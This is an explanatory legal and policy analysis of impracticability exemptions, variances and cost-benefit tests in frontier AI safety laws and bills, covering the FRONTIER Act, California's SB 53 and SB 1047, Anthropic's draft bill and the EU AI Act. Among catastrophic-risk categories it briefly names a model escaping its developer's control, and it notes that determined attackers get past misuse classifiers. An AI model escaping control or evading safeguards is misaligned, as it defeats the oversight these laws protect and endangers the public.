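# Impracticability exemptions and cost-benefit tests in frontier AI safety requirements

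## What are impracticability exemptions, variances and cost-benefit gates?

An impracticability exemption excuses a firm from a legal requirement if the firm shows that it cannot meet the requirement, or cannot do so at a tolerable cost. Regulators of workplaces, chemicals and vehicles have worked with such exemptions for decades. These exemptions now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because legislators have begun to write safety duties for the companies that train the most capable models.

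Suppose one of those duties requires large AI developers to protect their model weights from theft by the best-resourced foreign intelligence services. Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies them has the model. One developer objects that no company can do this. Another says a company could, with isolated buildings, vetted staff and purpose-built hardware, but the expense would ruin it. The law's drafters had to decide in advance how it would treat each objection.

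The case is invented, but the first reply has some support. Anthropic (2026) cited a RAND report on the security of model weights when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. The research organisation's highest security level, SL5, aims to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions, and RAND described it as "currently not possible". If a legislature made SL5 the legal minimum, every developer could cite that assessment in response.

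A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations, and California's SB 53 adds a tier of "large" frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its models. An independent verifier is an outside organisation that audits a developer's safety practices under a law or bill.

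### Why legislators write such clauses

Legislatures write rules without knowing every situation those rules will cover. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, sets out the standard case for flexibility in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017). It observes that general laws sometimes fit a particular situation badly, and that emergencies can make compliance impossible or impracticable. The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* (2018) gives the example of Hurricane Sandy, after which the Federal Transit Administration issued blanket waivers of several provisions. It also mentions drones as a new technology that calls for similar adaptability.

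Rules can also require measures that have little or no benefit. For example, guarding a model's weights against theft is pointless if the developer has already released them publicly, and running a particular test is of little use once every new model passes it.

ACUS warns that an agency that excuses some firms from a rule and holds others to it can appear biased, or be biased. It also advises an agency that keeps granting similar waivers to consider revising the regulation. That seems right, because when many applicants qualify for waivers, the rule itself is usually wrong.

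Drafters can try to avoid the problem by leaving the required technical level out of the statute. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for this. The bill would license verifiers to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, rather than set detailed technical standards itself. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Such wording reduces a developer's need for an exemption, since the developer can argue that what it already does is adequate. Feasibility and cost are still disputed, but as part of deciding what counts as adequate, which outsiders may find harder to follow.

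### Technical and economic impracticability

Technical impracticability means that no available method would meet the requirement, however much the firm spends. Economic impracticability, or hardship, means that the firm could comply, but only at a cost the law treats as too high. A regulator can check a technical claim against what rivals and laboratories have achieved. For an economic claim, the regulator has to rely largely on the firm's own accounts and forecasts, and to judge how much cost is too much.

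In AI, these categories are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Anthropic reports that it implemented its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections against misuse and weight theft, alone and at reasonable cost. It writes that the more robust protections in its earlier policy might prove impossible to implement without collective action, and it quotes RAND's expectation that SL5 will probably need help from the national security community. Some safeguards may therefore be possible only for a company with government support, so a statute that excuses "impossible" duties has to specify for whom they must be impossible.

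It also has to specify what the firm may go on doing. A developer that cannot secure a model to the required level can still comply by not training it. "We cannot comply" nearly always means "we cannot comply and keep building this product". Anthropic's earlier policy took the strict view of this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Under a promise of that kind, technical impracticability leads to a halt. Under an exemption clause the same facts lead to permission to proceed. (Anthropic now argues, on GovAI's account, that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them.)

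### Variances and gates

A variance is an authority's permission for one firm to depart from a rule, usually with conditions and a time limit. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, describes a variance as an alternative procedure for complying with part of a standard. OSHA (2025) lists four types: temporary, experimental, permanent and national-defence.

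A temporary variance delays the date by which an employer must comply with a new standard. A permanent variance lets the employer use a different method permanently, provided that workers end up at least as safe. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) similarly contemplates AI providers that can demonstrate equal or superior safety by alternative means. In its fact sheet, OSHA rules out lack of money as a ground for a temporary variance, and in its program guidance it does the same for a permanent one. Under OSHA's rules, the second developer in the opening case would immediately be refused a variance, while the first might get more time.

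A cost-benefit gate is a condition that a requirement binds only if its benefits justify its costs. It usually applies to the rule as a whole, before any firm has asked for relief. Congress enacted a weaker, related test for military AI. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, directs the Secretary of Defense to write security requirements for contractors that develop or host AI systems, including their weights, for the department. The strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The Secretary must weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefit, but the section does not void a requirement whose costs turn out higher, whereas a true gate would.

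### Four ways to combine burden and benefit

Many of these provisions contain a two-part test, which assesses burden or availability separately from benefit and sets how the two findings combine. The way they combine decides most cases, and four patterns are common. In pattern (a), used in the US nuclear backfit rule, the regulator must show both a substantial safety benefit and a justified cost before it may impose a duty. In pattern (b), the British "gross disproportion" standard, the duty binds unless the cost far exceeds the safety benefit. In pattern (c), the firm must show both that compliance is unavailable and that an exemption would serve a public interest. OSHA's national-defence variance requires only the second showing, in which the employer must establish that a departure is necessary to avoid serious impairment to the national defence. In pattern (d), the benefits of the product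 may excuse its risks.

A hypothetical example shows how much the four patterns differ. In it, theft of a model's weights has a 0.15% chance of leading to $100 billion of harm, an expected loss of $150 million. A $300 million security programme would cut the chance to 0.05% and the expected loss to $50 million, a safety benefit of $100 million. The model is worth $5 billion to its users and society.

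| Pattern | The duty binds if | Result when the evidence is too thin to settle the matter | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Regulator must justify | The regulator shows a substantial safety benefit and a justified cost | No duty | No duty: the cost is three times the benefit |
| (b) Disproportion | The firm fails to show that cost far exceeds safety benefit | Duty binds | Duty binds, unless the law counts threefold as "far" |
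| (c) Unavailable and in the public interest | The firm fails to show either point | Duty binds | Duty binds: a method exists |
| (d) Product benefit | The product's benefits do not outweigh its remaining risk | Depends on who must prove the comparison | No duty: $5 billion outweighs $150 million |

If the programme cost $1 million instead of $300 million, the regulator could justify the duty under (a), provided it could persuade a court that the benefit is substantial. The duty would still apply under (b) and (c). Nothing would change under (d), because the model's benefits exceed its risk even without the programme. Patterns (a) and (b) compare the cost of one more safety measure with what it achieves, whereas (d) compares the whole product's benefits with its whole risk, so it can fail to require even very cheap protections when the product is valuable. The FRONTIER Act uses a type (d)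 comparison as the benchmark for verifiers, although the bill also provides for minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could fill part of the gap.

Drafters can also attach a benefit override to an exemption. It requires a firm to carry out a measure, even one the firm has shown to be impracticable, if the measure would reduce risk substantially. This resembles (b), but with a fixed threshold of benefit instead of a ratio. The override makes the firm pay for a measure that is economically impracticable, but if the measure is technically impossible, the override either has no effect or amounts to an order to stop the regulated activity.

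### The two meanings of "substantial benefit"

So far, "benefit" has had two meanings. A safety benefit is the reduction in risk from a safety measure, and a large one is a reason to insist on compliance. A product benefit is the good that the regulated product does for its users and society, and a large one is a reason to grant the exemption, at least if compliance would delay or shrink the product.

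A carelessly drafted clause can therefore do the opposite of what was meant. If a clause says "the authority shall take into account whether the benefit is substantial", a regulator will read it as a ground for refusing an exemption, and a developer's lawyer will read it as a ground for granting one. The lawyer's reading would especially favour the most capable models, because they are likely to have both the largest product benefit and the largest risk.

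A calculation can also include a product's benefits by counting their loss or delay as a cost. Congress told the Secretary of Defense to weigh the cost of slowing AI development, which is largely the loss or delay of those benefits. This is legitimate, since delay has real costs. But it means a test that mentions only "costs" and "safety benefits" may still include the product's value, which for a frontier model can far exceed the price of guards and hardware.

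### Burden of proof, decider and stay

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic admits that some of its models clearly approached the danger thresholds in its own policy, and that it was unsure whether they had passed them. In the earlier example of a $300 million security programme, honest experts might put the safety benefit anywhere between $5 million and $2 billion. Under pattern (a), the regulator could not show that the benefit justifies the cost, so there would be no duty. Under pattern (b), the same estimates would leave the duty in place, because the developer could not show that the cost far exceeds the benefit.

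OSHA places the burden of proof on the employer, who must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the alternative method protects workers at least as well. The FRONTIER Act places it on the government when a developer contests an emergency order against a model, so the Secretary of Commerce must show that adequate evidence supports the order. One reason to put the burden on the firm in exemption cases is that the firm holds most of the facts about its own costs and systems, which a regulator would have to get from the firm before it could prove feasibility.

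It also matters who applies the test, because a regulator, a court, a verifier and the developer itself could apply the same words and reach different answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the FRONTIER Act leaves AI companies to perform the cost-benefit analysis on whether to deploy a high-risk model, although they have a strong incentive to release it. That is accurate for the release decision. The bill provides two checks after the company has made that judgement. A verifier for the largest developers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend a model.

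Finally, a stay pending decision suspends a duty while a request for exemption is under consideration. An employer can ask OSHA for an interim order that, if granted, lets work continue under existing conditions until the agency rules on the variance. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer's lawsuit does not suspend an emergency order unless the court decides that it should.

In a fast-moving field, a stay can benefit a developer as much as the exemption itself. Suppose an authority takes twelve months to decide on a request, and the developer replaces the model after nine. An automatic stay would excuse that model for its whole commercial life, even if the authority then rejected the request. Anthropic describes the same mismatch in its safety research, where laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. An automatic stay also benefits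 developers whose applications are weak, and they can prolong it by answering the authority's questions slowly.

Refusing every stay would leave a developer whose claim is true breaking the law each day it waits. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for breaching its transparency duties is up to $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a year of waiting could cost $365 million for a single violation. A middle course is to grant a stay with conditions. An employer seeking a temporary variance, for example, must show OSHA that it is taking all available steps to protect workers in the meantime. Similarly, the developer in the opening case would have to apply every protection short of the disputed level from the day it files.

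## Where do cost and benefit tests appear in frontier AI laws and bills?

No frontier AI law in force in the United States, and none of the 2026 House bills, exempts a developer who shows that a safety duty is impracticable. Cost and benefit appear in these texts less explicitly. The House bills define acceptable risk in relation to a model's benefits, and a draft from Anthropic would have a judge consider the harm of blocking a model. State laws let developers rewrite the frameworks that bind them. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to an impracticability exemption, because some of its duties apply only as far as they are "technically feasible".

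The federal texts were all still proposals in October 2026. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft, and they developed its frontier AI provisions into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The House referred that bill to two committees on 23 July and had taken no further action by early September. Anthropic's draft became public on 16 October, when Politico published a text the company had been showing to lawmakers. Congress was then out of session until after the November elections, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had also drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risk.

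The table places the main clauses among the four patterns described earlier. Several fit only in part.

| Clause | What it weighs | Nearest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| June draft and FRONTIER Act: "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | The model's whole benefit against its whole remaining catastrophic risk | (d) |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk alone | None; the government has the burden, as in (a), but cost plays no part |
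| Anthropic draft: court orders | Imminent risk, and the harm that an order would cause | (a), with lost product benefit among the costs |
| California's SB 53: changes to a framework | Nothing; the developer publishes its reasons | None; a variance the developer grants itself |
| EU AI Act: "technically feasible" | Availability alone | The first half of (c) |
| EU AI Act: Article 46 | Public interest | The second half of (c) |
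| EU Code of Practice: substitute security measures | Whether the substitute meets the same objective | None; close to OSHA's permanent variance |

### A model's benefits as the measure of acceptable risk

The June draft defines acceptable mitigation as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and magnitude of both. The FRONTIER Act keeps this definition and adds only that the model must be available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce. This addition ties the test to Congress's power over commerce but doesn't change what must be weighed.

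Let B be the model's expected benefits, m the developer's safeguards, and R(m) the catastrophic risk that remains with those safeguards in place. Mitigation is acceptable if B > R(m). The definition does not include the cost of safeguards.

That omission can hurt developers as well as help them. A very valuable model can pass without even cheap protections, as in the earlier $1 million example. But if R(m) stays above B under every known safeguard, the model fails, and the developer cannot argue that nobody could have done better or that doing better would ruin it. For a model more dangerous than it is useful, the definition is therefore stricter than a rule with an impracticability exemption. Few developers will concede that they have built such a model, so most disputes would be about the estimates of B and R.

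The FRONTIER Act counts benefits more broadly than risks. It puts no limit on which benefits count, but a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from certain kinds of event, such as help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The sponsors kept the June draft's wording of the balance but changed the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition now includes help with cyber weapons, but it also requires all the harm to arise from a single incident. Ten separate cyberattacks that each destroyed $300 million of property would therefore not count, while every hour of work the model saved could count towards B.

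Safeguards can also reduce B. A filter that refuses questions about dangerous viruses lowers the risk of a biological attack, but it also blocks some vaccine researchers. A developer could cite the definition to justify removing the filter, as long as B still exceeded R without it.

Independent verifiers would make these estimates for the largest developers. To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan of its methods to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to find every element adequate. The official would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had passed turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard, which it calls "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic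 risk", but that description leaves out the benefits. Two verifiers could agree completely about a model's dangers and still disagree about whether it passes, because one expects AI to contribute more to drug discovery.

### What follows if a model falls short

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the definition the "benchmark" for a verifier's assessment. The word is accurate because the FRONTIER Act does not penalize a developer for failing to meet the definition. After receiving a verifier's report, a developer has 14 days to describe the corrective actions it has taken or intends to take. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether they are adequate. Within 30 days of the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and that opinion. A developer faces civil penalties if it fails to retain a verifier,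 denies it access, does not file these documents or misrepresents something material in them, but not if it rejects the verifier's advice and reports that it has done so.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law and AI noticed the same problem in the June draft, which did not make clear what happens if mitigations are inadequate or nonexistent. He thought the regulator might use its rulemaking power to fill the gap, but doubted that courts would accept so broad a reading of that power. The FRONTIER Act goes somewhat further. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover the "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", although that phrase could refer to the verifiers' own failings and not the developers'. The Act also provides for the referral for an emergency order, but only where the catastrophic risk is imminent.

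Short of that, a developer who thought a recommendation too expensive would hardly need an exemption. It could decline the recommendation and accept an unfavourable opinion, along with the publicity from having to publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report. That may put real pressure on a company that sells to banks and governments, but it is much weaker than a duty to follow the recommendation.

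The minimum requirements for frameworks could also make a safeguard compulsory. The Under Secretary must issue them within 180 days and review them every year, and a developer who breaks its published framework can be fined. If the requirements set a specific level of security for model weights, the balance of benefits and risks would no longer be the only standard. The bill does not specify how demanding the requirements should be.

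### Traces of exemption language in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act does not contain the words "impracticable", "waiver" or "variance". It uses "feasible" for whether a state attorney general can notify the federal government before suing, and "practicable" for how quickly a verifier must refer an imminent danger and how much of a report to Congress can be unclassified. It uses "exempt" to make verifiers' reports exempt from disclosure under freedom-of-information requests.

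The word "reasonable" has more effect. A developer is not liable for an inaccurate statement in a transparency report if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The developer may also impose reasonable security protocols on a verifier if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential information. A company could use such protocols to slow an assessment, but the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

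Two clauses resemble small variances, but they change only the timing or audience of a report and do not relax any safeguard. Every three months, large developers must summarise the risks from their internal use of models, unless they and the Under Secretary agree on "another reasonable schedule". A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons may postpone the public transparency report, as long as it gives the report to the Under Secretary by deployment.

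The burden on companies matters most in the rules on which developers the Act covers. The Under Secretary may raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the Act. When setting them, the official must consider the cost of training models, inflation and the expected effect on the companies concerned. A higher threshold would free a whole class of developers from the Act, but it would not be a hardship exemption, because the thresholds must still cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, however much compliance costs them.

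### Stopping a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power contains no cost or feasibility test. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is "present or impending", regardless of the developer's losses. The order must describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, but the Secretary may issue the order even if no such action exists. A developer who argues that the problem has no technical solution would in effect be giving the Secretary a reason to suspend the model for longer.

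Cost can still influence the scope of an order. The Secretary may restrict particular users, purposes or channels of access, so an order could block a model's riskiest tools and leave the rest available. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it. The Secretary must answer a request to lift an order within 14 days. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for violating the transparency duties.

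Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, but gives the decision to a judge. The Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, users and the public.

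This is closest to pattern (a), since the government must first establish a grave risk and the court then considers the cost of acting on it. However, much of the harm to users would be the loss of the product, so that cost is larger for more useful models.

### The dispute over Anthropic's balancing clause

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the weighing is one-sided because the judge must consider what the public loses if the court blocks the model, but is not told to consider what the public may suffer if the court does not. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argues that together these provisions would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

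An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's purpose, telling the news agency AFP that it would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments" of the most powerful models. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the company wants the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, supported by an evaluator's assessment. He said the draft translates Anthropic's policy ideas but omits some of what the company would eventually like to see in law. He also promised changes to the provisions that override state law, so that states could, for example, regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces Cimino's reply and rejects it, arguing that it offers marginal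 fixes to a draft that was fundamentally wrong.

These statements explain why Anthropic wants a power to block models, but not why a court should have a list of the harms of blocking and none of the harms of waiting.

A stronger defence of the clause is that the court would issue an order only if the government had established an imminent catastrophic risk, so the judge would already have evidence of the danger of inaction. American courts also commonly consider hardship to the parties and the public interest before granting an injunction, and the clause partly restates that practice. But courts ordinarily weigh hardship on both sides. If the statute names only one side's considerations, the developer's lawyers will argue that Congress meant to give those considerations special weight. Naming both sides' considerations would take only a few more words and would remove that argument, with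 no obvious loss to Anthropic.

Even a symmetrical clause could leave a dangerous model running. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm over the next three months, an expected loss of $4 billion. Suppose also that blocking it for that time would cost its developer and users $9 billion. A judge who compared expected values would leave the model available. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop it, because the Secretary would not weigh the $9 billion in making the finding. This assumes that a 2% chance is material enough to count as a catastrophic risk. Congress therefore faces a more basic choice about whether product benefits should count at all once a catastrophe is imminent.

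The sequence of events may matter as much as the weighing of costs and benefits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if the danger is too close. The Secretary's order then takes effect when the developer receives it, and the main argument over it comes afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to win in court first. The model remains available in the meantime unless the judge grants interim relief, which has much the same effect as an automatic stay for the developer.

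Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, and to worry about an official who can stop a model on political grounds. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the company had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Bullock calls the government's response heavy-handed, and criticises its questionable legal basis and the lack of due process for the company. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News.

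The FRONTIER Act already addresses part of that worry, though. It requires written findings for a final order and a decision within 30 days when a developer asks for a hearing. It also makes this procedure the only one by which a federal official may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so export controls could no longer be used for that purpose. A court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and could not decide the matter afresh. Courts ordinarily could not review a provisional order until a final one had followed.

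Hashim also objects that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology advances. Parts of a statute are more likely to become obsolete if no agency can revise them, and developers will then have better grounds for wanting exemptions.

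### State laws and the self-granted variance

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. The law has no impracticability exemption and hardly needs one, because each developer chooses most of its own commitments. A company that finds a commitment too expensive can change it. If the change is material, the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

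This works like a variance that the developer grants itself. Unlike an employer seeking a permanent variance from OSHA, the developer does not have to apply or show that the new safeguard is as good as the old one. The change never expires. The developer can also justify the change after making it. For example, it could weaken a testing commitment on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and give its reasons on 31 March. It would still have to report on the model when releasing it, but that report would describe tests under the weaker framework.

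The justification has some value because journalists, employees and customers can compare the two versions and criticise the reasons, and because false reasons create legal risk. But SB 53 sets no standard for those reasons. "A competitor has released a similar model without this safeguard" would be a sufficient justification under the statute, and some company policies already contain clauses to that effect.

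A developer can also avoid the need for amendments by promising little from the start. Bullock observes that companies can comply with SB 53 by publishing documents that cover the required topics without saying anything meaningful. His example is xAI, whose framework describes its practices only in cursory, general terms. He reads the statute as providing no realistic way to make xAI match its competitors' level of detail. The law thus puts more legal pressure on developers with detailed frameworks than on those with vague ones, which gives the former a reason to make their frameworks vaguer.

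New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow California's disclosure approach, and Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical to California's. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have had to judge how much risk is reasonable, which they mostly don't have to do under the disclosure approach.

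Illinois adds an outside audit, which must follow generally accepted standards and best practices. Bullock calls the provisions well designed but expects the market to undermine them, because developers pay the auditors and the state has no explicit power to issue detailed rules. If the audit measures compliance with the framework as it stands, even a strict auditor could do little about a self-granted variance, since a developer could avoid a problem at the next audit by amending a commitment before breaking it.

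The federal bills copy the amendment mechanism, including the 30-day period, but the FRONTIER Act adds checks that SB 53 lacks. Developers could not amend their frameworks to fall below the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. For the largest developers, a verifier would also have to report within seven days if it determined that a material change to a model, or other new information, had invalidated its earlier favourable finding. But the bill would override state requirements on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so California could not replace the federal minimum requirements with stronger ones if they turned out to be weak.

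California's legislature dealt with the burden on developers mainly while drafting SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith from the ban on false statements. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These changes reduced the burden for every developer at once. A company therefore has no hardship case to bring later, but the public also cannot see whether a particular company needed the relief.

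### The exemption in SB 1047

California came closer to a formal exemption with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Early versions of the bill contained a "limited duty exemption", which would have exempted a developer from most of the bill's safety duties for a model if the developer determined that the model would not have, or come close to having, certain hazardous capabilities. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for later modifications.

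To qualify for this exemption, a developer had to show that its model was not dangerous. The cost of compliance was irrelevant, so despite its name this was not an impracticability exemption. The most capable models, for which the duties would have been most expensive, would have had the weakest claim to it. The flaw in the exemption was that developers judged for themselves whether a model qualified, partly before training, when nobody could be sure what the model would be able to do. Legislators removed the exemption before the bill reached the governor.

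The final version instead imposed a duty to take "reasonable care", which makes cost relevant again. In negligence law, American courts often explain reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a precaution is due if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or B < P × L (B is the burden of the precaution, not the benefit of a model). Strictly, the burden is compared with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. A court applying the formula literally would therefore not have required the earlier $300 million security programme, which prevented only $100 million of expected loss.

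### European feasibility and equivalence clauses

The EU AI Act refers to feasibility more openly, but mostly outside its rules for frontier models. Article 9 covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring or medical devices. It requires providers to use design to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify, as far as this is "technically feasible". This is a technical impracticability clause without a benefit test. Even if a provider proves that a design solution is impossible, it must still adopt adequate controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and the remaining risk must be acceptable.

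Article 50 comes closer to allowing for economic impracticability. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial, using methods that are effective and reliable as far as technically feasible. Feasibility depends partly on the costs of implementation and the state of the art. A provider can therefore argue that a method is too expensive to count as technically feasible, but the article sets no threshold for excessive cost.

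Article 46 is a true but narrow derogation. Providers of high-risk systems must normally complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before they put it on the market. A national authority may allow a system onto the market before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission lasts only while the assessment is under way, and the authority must first conclude that the system meets the substantive requirements. The provider does not have to show that the assessment was impossible or costly. The derogation resembles OSHA's national-defence variance, except that Article 46 postpones a procedure and leaves the safety standard in place.

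None of these clauses qualifies the Act's main duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks (the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm across the Union), and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Providers have flexibility because the Act uses words such as "adequate" and lets them choose their method. They may rely on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply, or show the European Commission that they comply by alternative adequate means.

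The Code's principle of proportionality says that the effort a provider puts into assessing and mitigating a risk should match the seriousness of that risk. This differs from matching effort to the provider's finances, and it implies more work for the most dangerous models. The Code does make a concession to cost by allowing simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, but few companies of that size train frontier models.

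The Code's security chapter contains the closest European counterpart to a permanent variance. It lists specific protections for model weights but lets a provider substitute others that achieve the same objective, for example because its computing infrastructure is unusual. As in California, a provider that changes its safety framework must record how and why. It must also give the updated version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. The AI Office can then ask whether the substitute protects the weights as effectively as the measure it replaced. Under SB 53, a developer who drops a security measure has to give a reason but does not have to replace the measure.

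## Which AI safety requirements could a developer call impracticable?

A developer could plausibly call only a few safety requirements technically impracticable: protecting model weights from the most capable states, stopping every determined misuser, and measuring some dangerous capabilities precisely. The developer's real objection to most others, including outside audits and pauses, would be the cost, or the fear that rivals will not bear the same cost.

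A developer could make a competitive claim that it can afford a safeguard only if its rivals adopt it too. A statute would probably treat this as a form of economic impracticability, but to assess it, a regulator has to look at the rivals as well as the developer's own accounts.

| Requirement | Likeliest claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights secure against state attackers | Technical at the highest level, economic or competitive below it | Simulated attacks by government-grade teams; practice at defence and intelligence sites |
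| Safeguards against determined misuse | Technical if every attacker must fail, otherwise economic | Results of bug bounties; share of harmless requests blocked; computing cost |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Technical for precision, economic for frequency | Whether separate teams reach the same result; staff time; length of trials |
| Safety case before training or release | Technical | The argument itself, and outsiders' attempts to refute it |
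| Outside audit | Shortage of auditors, or confidentiality | Auditors' bids and waiting times; audits that rivals have undergone |
| Pause in training or release | Competitive | Length and cost of earlier pauses; rivals' progress in the meantime |

### Security against state attackers

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, the highest of its five security levels. GovAI describes the next level down, SL4, as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic used to present that standard as its own commitment for future models, but version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, instead recommends it to the whole industry. The recommendation applies once models can replace the scarce experts needed to design novel chemical or biological weapons, or can automate top-tier research.

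Anthropic's own commitments are to keep its existing ASL-3 protections and, at the automated-research threshold, to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Since it plans moonshots, Anthropic presumably regards the problem as unsolved, so the claim that SL5 is technically impracticable still looks strong. The claim is weaker for SL4, because Anthropic says only that it cannot promise SL4 unilaterally and unconditionally, not that SL4 is impossible.

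Even if SL5 as a whole is impracticable, some of its individual measures may be practicable. A developer might be unable to stop the best foreign intelligence service but still be able to isolate its servers, vet its staff and limit who can copy the weights.

How much security a developer needs also depends on who else accepts the rules. Anthropic recommends defending model weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, and would not count the regime's members as threats to each other's weights. If a state with excellent hackers joined, the requirement could become much cheaper to meet.

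A developer can make a security standard practicable by narrowing the list of attackers it covers. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, reasoning that the threats in question did not warrant protection against such insiders. That may well be right, but if a law let developers choose which attackers to cover, they could in effect exempt themselves without applying for an exemption.

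### Safeguards against determined misuse

Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 is good evidence that some safeguards against misuse are practicable. The company built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the full set of protections in May 2025, and it reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons.

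These safeguards address people with modest resources and expertise, and Anthropic does not guarantee that the safeguards will stop even them, because attackers adapt. The wording of a duty therefore matters, because no developer could promise that nobody will ever get past its filters, but it could promise to run filters of a stated quality, pay outsiders to look for weaknesses and fix what they find within a set time.

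Some difficulties result from the developer's own choices. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw access, so a duty to do either becomes technically impossible to meet. Because the company could have complied before publication, an authority would have to decide whether to judge a claim of impracticability by the company's position before or after it published the weights.

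### Evaluations and safety cases

Developers have a better case that evaluations are technically impracticable than their critics sometimes acknowledge. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous.

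Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been just as troublesome. The company revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

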